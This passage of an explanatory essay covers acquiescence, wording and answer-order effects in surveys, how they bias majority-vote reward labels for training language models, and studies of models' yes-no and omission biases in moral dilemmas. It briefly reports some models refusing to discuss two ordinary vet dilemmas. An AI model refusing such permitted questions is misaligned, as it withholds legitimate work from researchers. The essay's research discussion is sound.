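Kalton and Schuman thought the dominant view by the early 1980s was that acquiescence, the tendency to agree, mattered little in psychological tests, though it might still matter in surveys. Part of the dispute is whether it is a lasting trait. In Krosnick's review, people's acquiescence correlates at about 0.75 with their acquiescence a month later, but only at about 0.35 after four years. Between different sets of yes-or-no questions asked on the same occasion, the correlation averages just 0.16. A general disposition therefore explains some acquiescence, but much of it depends on the questions and the respondent's mood. An older review, *The Psychology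 of Acquiescence*, notes that researchers first thought of it as how people answer when they are at a loss. Many raters facing a hard moral case are in that position.

Acquiescence can also make a minority belief look more common than it is. Researchers often measure belief in conspiracy theories by asking whether a claim is true, without offering a competing claim. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, randomly gave people opposite versions of such questions in surveys in the United States and China. For some conspiracy beliefs, acquiescence raised the estimate by about half, so a true figure of 20% would appear as 30%.

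Strong liberals and strong conservatives acquiesced more than independents did. In the IGCC interview *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, Hill says he and Roberts do not fully understand why, since people with strong ideologies might be expected to hold the most settled beliefs. He suspects the effect was unusually large on some questions because they ran in December 2020, when the subject was in the news.

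Some apparent acquiescence may come from inattentive or fraudulent respondents. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* traces one relationship in the original data to such responses in the survey panel, and concludes that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem. A developer who recruits raters from a similar panel could end up with the same kinds of responses in an answer key.

### Loaded words and the order of answers

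Wording also affects answers to questions that don't ask for a yes or no. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems. Some people are asked about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor." In 2010, two-thirds said the country spent too little on assistance to the poor, according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* Over the survey's history, support has been about 44 points lower when the question uses the word "welfare."

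In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Rasinski argues for an alternative to the usual explanation of such gaps, which was that wording persuades people and so changes their attitudes. One possibility is that the two phrases bring different programs and recipients to mind. This could easily happen with moral questions. A rater might approve of a doctor who "helps a patient to die" and oppose one who "ends a patient's life," even while considering the same doctor and patient.

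The order of the answers also affects which ones people choose. In 1984 the General Social Survey showed people a card listing 13 qualities in a child and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the usual order and the rest saw it reversed. Honesty was the most popular choice in both groups, but 65.7% chose it when it was third on the card and 48.4% when it was eleventh. Good manners was chosen by 26.4% when it was at the top and 10.1% when it was at the bottom. The two groups also differed somewhat in education, but this probably made the effect of order look smaller than it was.

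Krosnick's review finds that people who read a list of options tend to favor the early ones, while people who hear it mostly favor the last ones. Raters usually read their options, but choosing between "yes" and "no" is much less tiring than choosing from a list of 13, so the effect should be smaller. Kalton and Schuman cite one set of experiments, with four simple questions read aloud, in which the order of the options made a difference of about two points.

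### What the remedies fix

One remedy for acquiescence is to give half the sample a statement and the other half its reversal, then average the results. In the crime experiment, 59.6% blamed individuals on one form and 43.2% on the other, for an average of 51.4%. If the tendency to agree is equally strong on both forms, it raises one figure by as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels out in the average. Its effect on each figure is then half the gap between them, or about eight points.

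The same calculation works less well for Rugg's experiment. The average of 75% and 54% is 64.5% against the speeches. If 21% of people wanted the speeches neither forbidden nor allowed, the average counts half of them on each side and hides their middle position. Similarly, a person who answers both forms and agrees with everything gets a score halfway between the two views and looks like a moderate.

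Reversing a question also does not remove the effect of words that both forms share. "Does the country spend too little on welfare?" and "Does the country spend enough on welfare?" both contain "welfare", the word that changes people's answers. Asking more questions does not fix this either. Schuman and Presser (1977) conclude in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* that combining items into an index does not adequately solve the wording problem.

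A balanced question states both views and lets the respondent choose. In 1974 the General Social Survey had half its sample agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half chose between men being better suited, women being better suited, and the two being equal. Schuman and Scott (1988) compare the results, and those of a repeat in 1982, in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*:

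| Year | Agreed that men are better suited | Chose "men" on the balanced question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 47.0% | 33.1% | 13.9 points |
| 1982 | 37.7% | 24.4% | 13.3 points |

Each group had about 700 people. In 1982 the gap was 22 points among those with fewer than 12 years of schooling and only 4 among those with more than 12. Acquiescence may not explain all of it, because only the balanced question mentioned "equally suited". The share of people holding the belief fell by about nine points in eight years on both forms, so either form would have been adequate for measuring the trend.

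Kalton and Schuman report that "Do you favor X?" and "Do you favor or oppose X?" generally get similar answers. Spelling out an actual alternative can change the answers substantially, but it may do so by changing what people are choosing between. *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?* found that people who had answered a standard conspiracy question were more likely to endorse the belief later. It found no such effect when people chose between a conspiratorial and an ordinary explanation.

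Questions with item-specific answers ask people, for example, how satisfied they are, from not at all to extremely, instead of whether they agree that they are satisfied. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) tested this format in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* and found that it produced better data. The advantage held in most of the countries studied, according to the Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales*. The American National Election Study has adopted the format, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) mention in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

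Raters could also say how acceptable a doctor's help would be, from not at all to completely. But a verdict-only reward requires a yes or a no, so somebody would still have to decide how high a rating must be to count as a yes.

### How reference answers inherit the tilt

None of these experiments trained a model, and most of the respondents were members of the public, not paid annotators. Annotators who follow written guidelines may be less biased by wording, or they may pick up a bias from the guidelines. But if they answer at all like survey respondents, then whenever a question's wording makes them say yes more often, the reference answers will include those extra yeses, and a model rewarded for matching those answers will be rewarded for reproducing the bias.

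Suppose 45% of raters think it acceptable for a doctor to help a terminally ill adult to die, and 55% think it wrong. One group answers "Is it acceptable?" and a similar group answers "Is it wrong?" Acquiescence adds ten points to yes each time:

| Question | Really hold this view | Say yes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable? | 45% | 55% | Yes |
| Is it wrong? | 55% | 65% | Yes |

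When both questions in a reversed pair are labeled "yes," a model that says yes to both gets the full reward for contradicting itself. A model that gives the raters' real majority view, "no" and then "yes," gets half. The stricter reward, given only when both answers match their labels, would reward only the contradiction. Real surveys can produce such labels. In a majority-label dataset, both statements in the crime experiment would be labeled "agree."

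Keeping the individual answers makes the mistake less severe but does not remove it. If each answer is scored against a randomly chosen rater, always saying yes earns 0.60 on average and answering consistently earns 0.55, so training still leads the model to say yes to both. With supervised fine-tuning or a proper scoring rule, the model would learn the 55% and 65% rates of yes answers, and so would learn the actual size of the tilt toward yes.

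Contested questions are the most likely to be mislabeled. With a ten-point tilt toward yes, both majority labels are yes whenever real support is between 40% and 60%. If 70% really thought the doctor's help acceptable, 80% would say so and 40% would call it wrong, so both labels would be correct. A five-point tilt narrows this range to 45% to 55%.

Reversing the question can remove the tilt toward "yes" if developers do it when they collect the raters' answers. In the example, 55% of one group said the help was acceptable, and 35% of the other group said it was not wrong. The average is 45%, which is the real share who find the help acceptable. A developer who combined the two groups would therefore label the question about whether the help is acceptable "no" and the question about whether it is wrong "yes."

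Collecting answers to the first question only and inferring the label for its reversal by logic costs less. The dataset would look balanced, with one yes and one no for every pair, but the labels would be "yes, it is acceptable" and "no, it is not wrong," which is the view that most of the raters reject. A model trained on these labels could answer every reversed pair consistently and still have learned its verdict from the raters' habit of agreeing.

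## Survey experiments on forced choice and missing opinions

In the doctor question example, every rater had a view, and the wording pushed some toward yes. But some raters may never have thought about assisted dying, and others may be torn. A forced choice, which offers no "don't know", "it depends" or middle answer, gets a yes or no from all of them. Survey researchers have argued for decades about what such answers mean.

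### Answers that change between interviews

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans were asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had answered by flipping coins, 10 in 20 would have done so. He estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

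If everybody either holds a fixed view or flips a coin, and 13 in 20 people repeat their earlier answer, then only 30% hold a view. Half of the other 70% repeat themselves by luck. Converse tested this two-group model on a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electrical power. The test relied on a third interview. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted the 1960 answers better than the 1956 answers did. The two predicted equally well, and the model fitted almost perfectly on this question. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the public had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, but he concluded that many people have "nonattitudes", in that they hold no meaningful belief and pick an answer more or less at random.

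Achen's *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) instead traced nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. In this model, everyone has a stable position, but each answer contains new error because people must fit their position to loose wording and a few fixed options. The 1956 answers would then also predict the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers do, so Converse's most striking pattern is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

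Random errors should cancel out when researchers average several questions on one subject. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder did this in 2008 and found stable opinions on broad areas of policy, which supports Achen's explanation. But Converse could partly answer the charge that the questions were bad, because people who had brought up a subject without prompting gave much steadier answers to the same questions. The questions may have been vague mainly to people who knew little about the subject, in which case both explanations are partly right.

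### Several reasons, one answer

A schoolteacher interviewed in May 1987 strongly favored more government spending, saying education was in crisis. A month later the teacher wanted spending cut, saying government was too big, and didn't mention schools. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) use this case to argue that people's answers can change even when they are neither guessing nor misreading the question.

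In their account, most people hold opposing "considerations" (reasons to favor one side) on most issues. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially ones the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly the average of those. Someone who has four reasons for yes and one for no, and who answers from whichever one comes to mind, will say yes 80% of the time. If asked twice, that person will give two different answers 32% of the time.

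The teacher was one of 457 people in a study of attitudes toward job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Of these participants, 360 took part in a second interview. Half the sample answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds, and 36% to 48% of them expressed ambivalence, depending on the issue. The other half discussed both sides before answering, and about 75% of them showed some ambivalence. Yet only a few people volunteered "it depends" when answering the policy questions, so a survey that accepts such answers without offering them will miss most of the ambivalence.

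Among people who explained their answers afterward, 87% to 96% of those whose reasons all favored one side across both interviews repeated their answer. Of those whose reasons were evenly divided, 50% to 59% did, though there were only 7 to 11 such people per question. Reasons from a single interview barely predicted who would change their answer. The teacher, for example, gave a confident, one-sided explanation both times. A developer who collected such a rater's verdict and reasons in one session would have recorded a firm view, and a month later the opposite one.

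The considerations account also explains why an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Zaller and Feldman also cite work by Tourangeau and colleagues, who found that earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, but not at all among other people.

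The evidence fits less well with the account's prediction that thinking harder should make answers steadier. People who discussed both sides before answering were no more consistent from one month to the next. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, asking people to explain their attitudes made those attitudes less reliable predictors of their behavior, perhaps because people gave more weight to reasons they could easily put into words and less to their feelings. Having raters write out their reasons before they give a verdict may therefore change the verdict without making it more stable.

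Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, doubt that missing opinions or flawed questions cause most changes in survey answers. In 53 surveys, they asked a question with two possible answers twice, a few questions apart, and on average 23% of people changed their answer. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two candidates described by a list of characteristics, so respondents had the relevant facts on the screen both times. Improving the wording of four standard questions made no clear difference.

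Putting the same priming question before both versions didn't help either, which Jenke and King take as evidence that considerations are not a main cause of the instability. But people can still recall different things after a shared prompt, which weakens the test. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, people learned that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and then voted in four contests. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, but 45% did something else, and the average across eight such experiments was about half.

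Consistency also depended on speed. People who spent about two seconds on a question changed their answers about half the time, as they would if answering at random. The rate fell to 22% among those who took about ten seconds, and was no lower among those who took longer. Paid annotators who hurry through moral dilemmas may answer more like the two-second group.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

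Around 1980 George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" they had invented, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with real but very obscure bills on monetary control and agricultural trade. When interviewers began by offering a "no opinion" option, the share giving an opinion fell to about one in ten in both studies.

*Fictitious issues revisited* finds that people who offer opinions on fictitious issues don't answer at random. They work out what the question probably means and answer that, drawing on party loyalties and the news. Their opinions therefore can't be expected to cancel out over many raters, as random noise would. Interest in politics makes people more likely to offer an opinion on a fictitious issue, while knowledge makes them somewhat less likely.

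Raters could do the same with an unfamiliar moral term. A rater who has never heard of palliative sedation may take it to mean strong painkillers and answer yes when asked whether it is acceptable. If many raters make the same guess, collecting more answers will not remove the error, and the dataset will contain a large, consistent majority on a question few of them understood.

### What an exit does to the answers

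The argument for a "don't know" option is that it removes answers with no opinion behind them. *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability* (McClendon and Alwin, 1993) describes this expectation as common among survey researchers. Krosnick and colleagues challenged this expectation in 2002, using interviews from around 1990. They found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. They attributed this to satisficing, in which people choose "no opinion" to avoid the work of forming an opinion, even when they could have formed one.

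Zaller and Feldman's data point the other way, though not conclusively. People who explained their answers afterward had an explicit option to give no opinion on the policy question, while those who discussed the issue beforehand did not. Among the less politically aware, 38% gave no opinion with the option and 4% without it. The less aware people who did answer were also more consistent when they'd had the option. Their answers in the two interviews correlated at an average of 0.68, compared with 0.47 in the group without it. There was no difference for the most aware. These results fit the idea that the option let people without opinions opt out, but discussing the issue first may also have made the other group's answers less stable, and the study's design doesn't separate the two effects.

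The strongest evidence for making people answer comes from questions about their own lives. Pew Research Center (2019) asked some people to select from a list all the misfortunes that had happened to them, and asked others to say yes or no to each one. Of those given the list, 13% said a health insurer had denied them coverage, compared with 19% of those who answered yes or no. The share reporting that they or a close relative had lost a job and struggled to find another rose from 51% to 63%, and the average increase was 8 points. The ranking of the items barely changed.

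Pew's explanation, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, is again satisficing. Checking a whole list takes discipline, and less motivated people stop once they've done enough. Pew treated the higher figures as more accurate. That is reasonable for events people tend to forget or leave out, but some of the extra yeses could come from acquiescence, which the study's design can't rule out.

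These results can be reconciled if the effect of letting people decline to answer depends on what they have to retrieve. Requiring an answer makes someone whose insurer refused a claim more likely to search their memory for it. People asked about the Public Affairs Act have no opinion to retrieve, so requiring an answer leads them to invent one. Many political and moral questions fall between these cases. A rater may have no stored verdict on assisted dying but many relevant beliefs about pain, consent and family pressure. A forced choice might prompt the rater to use those beliefs, or it might just produce whichever answer is easiest to give.

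Question format can affect the results even when nobody has to invent an opinion. Smyth and colleagues (2006) note that web surveys often use lists with boxes to tick, while telephone surveys typically ask for an answer on each item. If a developer showed raters ten acts and asked them to tick those that were wrong, the unticked acts would include some that raters had judged acceptable and others that they had skipped. Treating every unticked box as "not wrong" would make the answer key more permissive than the raters.

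In *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, Groeneman (2011) uses the practical rule of judging, before writing the answer options, whether nearly everyone can be expected to hold a view already. By that standard, a survey could omit "don't know" from a question about lying to a friend but would need to include it in one about palliative sedation.

A middle answer raises a different problem, because people choose it for different reasons. Zaller and Feldman reanalyze a national survey in which people placed themselves on two scales, one between cooperating with Russia and getting tougher, and the other between cutting government services and keeping them. Both scales had a midpoint, and people could also say they hadn't thought about the issue. Six months later, only about half gave the same answer, but just 13% on Russia and 10% on services had switched sides.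 Most of the changes were into or out of the middle or "unsure".

Only about one in four or five of those who chose the middle in January chose it again in June, so the midpoint did not identify a stable group of moderates. But it did let uncertain people avoid answering yes or no. Without it, some of their changes would have been recorded as a yes in one interview and a no in the next.

### Four states behind one "yes"

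Four raters might all say yes when asked whether a doctor may help a terminally ill adult to die:

| State | Why this rater says yes | Most useful follow-up, and the likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Thinks "help" means stronger painkillers | Reasons: talks about pain relief and never about causing death |
| Indifference | Wants to move on, and "yes" will do | Strength: wouldn't mind if the answer were no |
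| Ambivalence | Happened to think of a patient in pain, not one under pressure from relatives | Certainty and a repeat interview: feels unsure, or feels sure but says no next month |
| Firm view | Believes that adults may choose how they die | Repeat interview: says yes again, for much the same reasons |

None of these follow-ups is enough alone. The rater who misunderstood "help" may feel completely certain. An indifferent rater who always takes the easiest answer will say yes again next month and seem to hold a firm view. Asking how much the issue matters separates indifference from ambivalence but not ambivalence from a firm view, since the people with mixed feelings in Tourangeau's experiments cared a great deal. Firm views are worth the effort of identifying. *Belief Systems Today*, an assessment of Converse's legacy, argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much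 study as nonattitudes.

Collapsing the four states into yes or no can reverse a label. Suppose 30 of 100 raters firmly favor letting the doctor help, 40 are firmly opposed, and 30 have no settled view. If 25 of the unsettled raters say yes because the question makes them think of a patient in pain, the majority label is "yes" by 55 to 45, even though more of the settled raters say no. If all 30 unsettled raters had instead chosen a "don't know" option, the label would be "no". Which label is better depends on whose opinions it should represent, and a developer who offers only yes and no makes that choice without considering it.

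Soft labels have a related limit. In one group of 100 raters, 70 might firmly say yes and 30 firmly say no. In another, all 100 might be torn, each with a 70% chance of saying yes. Both groups produce a label of about 70% yes, so a model trained on it can't learn whether people disagree or the question is hard. Interviewing the raters again would distinguish the groups. Nobody in the first group would change their answer, while about 42% of the second group would (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because people can switch in either direction).

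### When the respondent is being trained

A survey mostly doesn't change the people who take it, whereas in reinforcement learning each scored answer changes the model that gave it. Surveys can therefore show how a forced choice hides uncertainty, but not the effect of rewarding one of the two answers thousands of times.

A model is easier than a person to interview repeatedly, because a developer can ask it the same question in separate conversations and it won't remember the earlier ones. If it says yes 70% of the time, two of its answers will differ 42% of the time, as in the torn group. If training raises that to 98% yes, as in the earlier example with a penalty, two answers will differ about 4% of the time. The model would then have a firm view by the repeat-interview test, even if it understood the question no better than before.

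Even without such training, steady answers may also be weaker evidence of a view in a model than in a person. Jenke and King had Anthropic's model Claude play 1,500 survey respondents matched to their human sample in age, education, politics and other traits. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the people did, which Jenke and King attribute to the known tendency of language models to give overly uniform answers. Asking a model for reasons on both sides, before training as well as after, would better show whether it had a view or had only learned which answer to give.

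## Tests of finished models with reversed questions

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still be responding to how the question is asked. Huang had ten models rate twenty moral dilemmas in many formats, several times in each. Typically, about a tenth of the variation in a model's ratings of a dilemma came from repeating the same question, and the rest came from changing the format. Repeating a question therefore reveals much less about a model than about a person, so researchers reverse the question instead.

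404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. You could ask a model whether to leave the call to help, or whether to stay on the call rather than help. A model that says "no" to both questions is telling you to stay in the first case and to leave in the second. Two people in the same situation could therefore get opposite advice because they worded the question differently.

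### A lean toward "no" in moral dilemmas

The example illustrates a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people. Dolan (2025) describes the paper's four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In Study 1, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. They also answered nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

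On the group problems, the models were more altruistic than the people. On the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good. For example, when asked about legalizing a controversial practice that would benefit public health, the models tended to recommend leaving the law alone.

An omission bias is different from a habit of saying "no", although the two often produce the same answer. A model that prefers inaction would answer "no" to leaving the call and "yes" to staying on it, whereas a model that habitually says "no" would answer "no" to both. In Study 2, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to tell these biases apart. Most of the models had both, while the people showed no yes-no bias. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers name GPT-4o as the exception.

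Study 3 repeated the comparison with 491 people and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The models again leaned toward inaction and toward "no", but the people did not.

It is a little surprising that people showed no lean, since survey respondents often agree with whatever statement they are given. A sample of a few hundred could miss a small lean, and people may pay more attention to a vivid dilemma than to a telephone survey. But Dolan reports that rewording changed the models' answers far more than the people's, so a small lean among the people would not change the comparison much.

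### Before and after chatbot training

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The first was the pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text. The second was the chatbot, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations. The third was Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two versions did not.

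All three versions began with the same kind of pretraining, so the chatbot's biases most likely come from post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots. Maier was more definite, telling Dolan that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases. The paper's "likely" is better justified by a comparison of three models, because a pretrained model has not learned to answer questions, and its answers may be too erratic for a bias to stand out.

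Study 4 also did not vary the parts of post-training one at a time. These can include example conversations, safety rules, people's ratings of responses and several kinds of reward. The results therefore cannot show whether a verdict-only reward contributed to the lean toward "no", or even whether Meta used one on moral questions.

Centaur's result is easier to explain because it learned to reproduce people's answers. The people in these studies had no lean toward "no", so a good imitation of them should have none. This fits the earlier calculation, in which supervised fine-tuning on individual answers preserved the raters' 70–30 split. But Centaur also learned from different data than the chatbot, so the training method may not explain the difference.

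Maier argues that people's ratings of responses, a common basis for chatbot training, are not enough to detect such biases. In the roommate example, each "no" could come with sensible advice, so a rater who saw only one answer would have no reason to object. A verdict-only reward also misses the contradiction unless the training set contains both questions.

### Legal questions in three languages

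Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models share the human tendency to agree, using nine tasks in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

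In English, the models said "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31% to 203% more often than they had picked the second option in the neutral question. GPT-4o, for instance, picked the second option 1,265 times in 3,394 questions and said "no" 2,145 times. When asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had picked the second option. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

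The comparison is sound for the plain question, where "no" and the second option mean the same thing. It is not sound for the "disagree" question, where "no" means the first option. Llama-3.1-8B picked the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have said "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times. It did so 1,390 times. Braun's counts can instead be treated as reversed pairs, in which a consistent model says "no" to exactly half of the questions:

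| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

On these pairs, four models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o was nearly balanced. All five chose the second option more often in both versions than in the neutral question. The neutral question always listed the first option first, so a preference for whichever option was listed first could explain that shift without any bias toward "no".

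Braun's experiment is good evidence that the format of a question changes a model's answers, but weak evidence for a general tendency to answer "no". The German and Polish results show no clear pattern across models. Braun used only legal texts and tried only one wording of each version.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of dilemmas. In one, a deer is badly injured and a friend could end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is, "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the other, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that consistently favors either outcome should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

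Lee and colleagues count "no" to both versions of a dilemma as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. Across 218 dilemmas, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Within each family, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one, at 11% versus 49% for Llama and 30% versus 55% for Gemma. Gemini also showed action bias on another 23% of the dilemmas, so it gave the same answer to both versions 29% of the time.

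These figures cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. Also asking "Will you hold back?" would separate them, since a model that prefers inaction would answer "yes".

Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept those on which at least two of the philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight tested models, which were not assigned a role, said "no" to both versions of about 30% of these contested dilemmas, compared with 12% of a random sample of the rest. Prompts that told a model to consider moral principles before answering reduced this bias, though some of the improvement came with a shift toward saying "yes" to both versions.

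### Taking the word "no" apart

Huang's experiment separates the effects of the word "no", the last position on the page and the negative verdict, which usually occur together. Nineteen of its twenty dilemmas come from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the models could reason before answering, and collected 1.35 million answers. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to discuss the two about a vet.

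The experiment changes one word in a question, so that "Do you approve of this act?" becomes "Do you oppose this act?" A model with a settled view should change its answer. Researchers can score a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" by adding the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions and subtracting 1. A consistent model scores 0, a model that always says "no" scores −1, and one that always says "yes" scores +1.

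Huang then swaps the order of the options in half the questions, so that they end with "no or yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, scored −0.91 with "yes or no", meaning about 95% of its answers were "no". The published components imply a score of about −0.48 with "no or yes". The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the model's bias toward the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias toward the last option.

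For some models the order matters even more. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given full question pairs like those Cheung and colleagues used, it answered only 6% of the pairs consistently if the questions ended with "yes or no", but 67% if they ended with "no or yes". If the older models in Cheung and colleagues' studies behaved similarly, part of their lean toward "no" may have been a lean toward whichever option came last.

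The word "no" still always gives the negative verdict, so the effect of the word can't be separated from the effect of the verdict. Huang therefore replaces the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Reversing the verb, the letters and their order in every combination makes eight versions of each question. Averaging over the letters and their order leaves only the effect of the verdict.

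| Score, without reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "yes or no" test | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull toward the affirmative verdict, with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet's huge lean toward "no" was therefore not a tendency to reject things. With letters, it favored almost neither verdict, though it now avoided the letter A, with a score of −0.40. That part of the result is less secure because only 11 dilemmas had complete sets of usable answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) also found that models' judgments changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

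GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary test. When letters replaced the verdict words, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, so it often affirmed both that it approved of an act and that it opposed it. Numbers and plus and minus signs gave similar results. The ordinary test may not have shown this bias because it measures bias toward a word and bias toward a verdict together, and the two can cancel if they are opposite. Alternatively, the unfamiliar labels may have created a bias that does not exist with ordinary words.

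In a follow-up, Huang reversed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while its score on the ordinary test fell from −0.08 to −0.35. The Luna result therefore depends on how the researcher reverses the question, and the same model can look unbiased, inclined to affirm or inclined to say "no".

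The paper's conclusion changed as Huang added models. The first version, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reported a verdict pull of about zero in every leading model and a substantial yes-no bias only in Claude models. The later version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, dropped the general claim because Luna was an exception, and concluded that the mixture of pulls differs from model to model.

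### Why close cases suffer most

Rewording a question can change a model's verdict when the model is nearly undecided, but not when it is sure of its view. In Huang's formula, the probability that a model endorses an act is σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the reverse. θ is the model's own rating of the act, from −1 to +1, and m is how much the wording shifts that rating. A larger s means that the probability of endorsement rises more gradually with the rating, so a decisive model has a small s. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

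For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the pull of the word gives m ≈ 0.11 and s ≈ 0.20. On a balanced dilemma (θ = 0), the model endorses the act 63% of the time under one wording and 37% under the other. On an act it rates at 0.8, the figures are 99% and 97%. The wording shifts the rating by the same amount in both cases, but it changes the model's usual verdict only on the balanced dilemma.

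Human raters' tendency to agree likewise distorted majority labels only on closely divided questions. A developer who tests a model on easy cases will therefore find little bias, even if the model's answers to contested questions largely reflect a default yes or no.

An average close to zero can also have several causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the word still had little effect on its answers, which is fairly good evidence of resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so the wording had few chances to affect it. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the test could barely measure its susceptibility.

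### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers usually shrinks the largest biases. Sonnet 4.5's score on the ordinary test moved toward zero by 0.70, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28. But reasoning did not help every model or reduce every kind of pull. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the pull of position, from −0.13 to −0.02, but left the pull of the word in place. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but leaned toward "yes" by 0.19 with a little reasoning and by 0.11 with more. Luna's score on the ordinary test hardly changed, while its pull toward the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

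Some of the improvement comes from models leaning clearly to one side on more dilemmas. With reasoning, Haiku 4.5's shift due to the word, m, fell by 59%, but s fell by about as much. For a perfectly balanced dilemma, the formula depends on m divided by s, which went from −1.11 to −1.21. This estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that Haiku was as easily swayed as before on balanced dilemmas and that fewer dilemmas were balanced for it.

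A model also may not reason even when asked to. At a low-effort setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, so anyone who recorded only the setting would have attributed results to reasoning that never took place.

Huang found no consistent relationship between a model's bias and its size or release date. Huang also cites Parikh's *Tag Questions and the Generational Reversal of Sycophancy Across 45 Language Models* (2026), which reports a trend between generations of models. A tag question ends in a phrase such as "isn't it?" that hints at the answer the speaker expects. Both findings could be true, because the approve-and-oppose questions contain no hint of what the user believes.

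### Views that survive a change of format

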